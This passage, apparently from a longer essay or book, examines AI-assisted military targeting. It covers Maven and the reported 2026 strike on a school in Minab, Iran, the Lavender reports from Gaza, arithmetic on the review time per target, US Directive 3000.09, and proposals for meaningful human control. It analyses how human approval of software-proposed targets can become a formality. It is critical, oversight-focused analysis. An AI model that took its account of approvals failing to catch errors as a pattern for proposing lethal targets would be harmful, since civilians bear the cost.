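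The panel recommended giving operators more control. More control helps only if they also get better information, such as a working link to other radars or a map of the routes assigned to friendly aircraft. Even correct information may not be enough. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the plane climbing, but crew members under great stress told the captain it was descending.

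### From a picture to a strike

Attacking a building chosen from intelligence is a different task because the building will usually still be there tomorrow. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Maven, the US military's main software for this work, built by the data company Palantir. Maven combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it 179 sources of data.

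| Step | What software can do | How an error can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Draw a box around a possible target in a picture | Nobody looks closely at the object in the box |
| Identifying | Match the place with existing records | An old record still lists a school as a barracks |
| Estimating civilian harm | Show which civilians are nearby | The estimate assumes that the building is military |
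| Approving | Compare aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike | The officer sees a finished proposal, not the doubts behind it |
| Striking | Pass on the order | The weapon hits exactly where someone aimed it |
| Assessing | Show video of the damage | The video shows rubble but not who was inside |

Because of the last two steps, a machine loop cannot correct the earlier ones. The system soon receives a signal that the weapon hit and destroyed the chosen building, but the signal is the same whether the building was a barracks or a school. Evidence that the target was wrong comes from hospitals, relatives, journalists and investigators, often in territory the attacker does not control. That evidence comes after people have been killed, and the victims had no way to complain to the people who ran the system.

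### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That day at least one missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm, puts it at 157 or more, and other counts are higher.

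By June, the US government had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base, according to Airwars. The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so the role of AI remains officially unresolved.

Most of what is known about the cause of the Minab school strike comes from press reports that cite officials, and these do not fully agree. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that investigators were examining whether AI was to blame. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) recounts that the officials blamed human error and thought new technology an unlikely cause. Klare also describes a preliminary military assessment that US maps did not show that the school, once part of a military base, had long been in civilian use. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*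 (2026) reported that Pentagon investigators had cited old intelligence and satellite images, and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. O'Connor adds ignored warnings to the list. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India, and the head of its UK business has argued that militaries decide how to use such tools (MyJoyOnline). Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude at the time of the strike. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. He said the military's use of Claude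 did not break the company's rules because a human makes the final decision. The New York Times described Claude as helping to identify points of interest rather than directly creating targets.

The accounts of human error and AI error may both be right. If someone failed to update a record, Maven could have proposed a target based on it, and an officer could have approved the target after looking at the same record. The officer's approval would then have added no protection. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a person did make the final decision in Minab. Even if he is right, that person may have had no way of knowing that the building was a school.

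Human oversight has been very slow to respond to the strike on a school in Iran. An unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the school site had been hit, yet more than 120 days later there was no public accounting. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported that the military had put off its own intelligence review (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. The military may have corrected its maps privately during that time, but outsiders cannot tell.

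### Minutes per target

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. The time available to check each one depends on how many teams share the work. The table illustrates this with invented team numbers and assumes that teams work around the clock and review each target once. The right-hand column uses the average for the first 38 days, about 340 targets a day.

| Review teams on duty | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 340 a day |
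|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 7 hours |

CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people worked in pairs on two 12-hour shifts and had to review 1,000 targets in a day, five pairs would be on duty at a time and would have about seven minutes per target. With 2,000 people on the same schedule, each pair would have 12 hours per target.

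The calculation probably understates the time available for the first day in Iran, since planners can prepare and review targets weeks before a war. If they did so for the Minab site, lack of time on 28 February is a poor excuse for the mistake, because someone could have ordered a new satellite image in January. Time pressure would matter more for targets that Maven proposed after the fighting began. According to Klare, the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

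As with refused loans, giving a reviewer more time helps little without new evidence. A reviewer would learn more from ten minutes with a recent picture of children in a playground than from an hour with an outdated record.

### The reports about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. They said the army relied on its output after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. They also said officers often spent some 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

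The Israeli army denied this, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers were right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At a 10% error rate, the program would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and checking each person's sex would have caught only the women among them. The review would have satisfied a rule requiring a person in the loop but stopped very few mistakes. However, the reports rely on anonymous accounts, and no independent party has tested the program's accuracy.

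### Arguments about speed

Commanders value speed because an enemy can move, hide or fire first. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the war, said that AI let leaders make better decisions faster than Iran could react. According to Klare, US officials also believe that rapid, repeated strikes stopped Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. A quick strike on a launcher can save the people its missile would have killed.

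Supporters also argue that AI reduces harm to civilians by telling military and civilian objects apart more reliably, as IBTimes Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War, Speeding 'Kill Chain'* reports. This is plausible because software that collects data could give analysts much more time to check, for example, whether a building is still a barracks. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled that before such tools, analysts spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

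Whether they get that time depends on how commanders use the hours saved. Commanders can check each target more thoroughly or attack more targets, and in Iran they attacked about ten times as many in a day as had been possible before Maven. More strikes can mean more mistakes even if the error rate falls. For example, if 2% of 100 daily strikes hit the wrong place, there are two mistakes a day, while a 1% error rate across 1,000 strikes produces ten.

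Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London quoted by MyJoyOnline, warns that prioritizing speed and scale leaves little time to verify that targets aren't civilian, and that people come to depend on the software. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the think tank Chatham House whom Klare cites, fears that approval could become a formality. No public experiment has measured how often officers who approve targets catch errors. Approval fatigue among programmers makes Amaral's concern credible, although an officer who knows that lives are at stake may be more careful than a software tester.

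Field evidence is scarce. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after an early version of Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures as 64 strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about two-thirds of the increase came from the greater number of strikes and the rest from more deaths per strike.

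These figures do not show that AI caused the increase, because President Trump had relaxed the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. But the figures also do not support the claim that AI made the strikes safer for civilians.

A faster system can also work towards the wrong goal. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling his superiors that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November. Like Wiener's bottle factory, the campaign met its daily numbers without achieving what its leaders wanted.

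### Human judgment and meaningful control

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, rewritten in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that defend bases and ships from sudden missile attacks do not need this review if an operator supervises them.

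US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person in the loop. That judgment can mean approving one shot, or setting the area and hours in which a missile defence system may fire by itself. This flexibility makes sense for a ship with 20 seconds to respond, but the directive sets no minimum standard for how well a person must understand a target.

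The definition of an autonomous weapon also excludes Maven, because a person orders each strike. A missile that flies to coordinates an officer approved may fully comply with the directive even if the officer had seven minutes and an outdated map. Contract terms can have the same limitation. CSIS reports that Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Even if fully enforced, the ban would not have prevented a strike that a person approved.

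Critics of autonomous weapons prefer the term "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The group says the technology must be predictable, the user must have accurate information about the weapon and where it will be used, people must be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. A system must respond to the facts and reasons that matter to the people in charge, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

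If the press reports about Minab are accurate, the strike failed the first of these conditions. The record did not show that children attended a school there, so this decisive reason not to attack had no effect on the decision. A signature would satisfy only part of the second condition. The main objection to "meaningful" is that it is as vague as "appropriate", so governments could accept the word while disagreeing about what it requires. However, "meaningful" does at least direct attention to what the person knew.

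Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked an expert group to work out the elements of an agreement before a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold additional talks in New York; Russia was among those opposed. No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The talks have concentrated on weapons that choose their own targets, so even a strong treaty might not cover software that proposes targets for people to approve.

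### What a check would have to include

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the risk depends more on whether anyone checks the results afterwards than on whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat those errors faster. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so companies do not build them. Palantir may now see a market for such features, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a new focus on civilian protection.

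Targeting software could be programmed not to send a building for approval if the latest picture of it is more than, say, 30 days old, or if any source lists a school or hospital at the address. It would have to refer these cases to someone who could order a new picture. This limit would delay some legitimate strikes, and an enemy might exploit it by putting false schools on public maps. An officer could still approve the strike after examining the new evidence.

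*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, calls for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Stopping every strike during a war could leave troops exposed, and commanders would resist it. A narrower pause could cover only targets that depend on the same records as the strike that caused the harm. After Minab, that might have meant delaying strikes on other former military sites until analysts had looked at recent pictures of each one.

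Machines can reasonably fire on their own at incoming missiles if commanders keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of the area or give the system a reliable way to recognise them. They can also search images and collect records for any kind of target. Before an attack on a building, a person should confirm its current use with evidence independent of the record that put it on the target list. Forces should attack only as many buildings as people can check this way. If ten teams are on duty around the clock and each check takes a team an hour, they can check 240 buildings a day, and the rest should wait.
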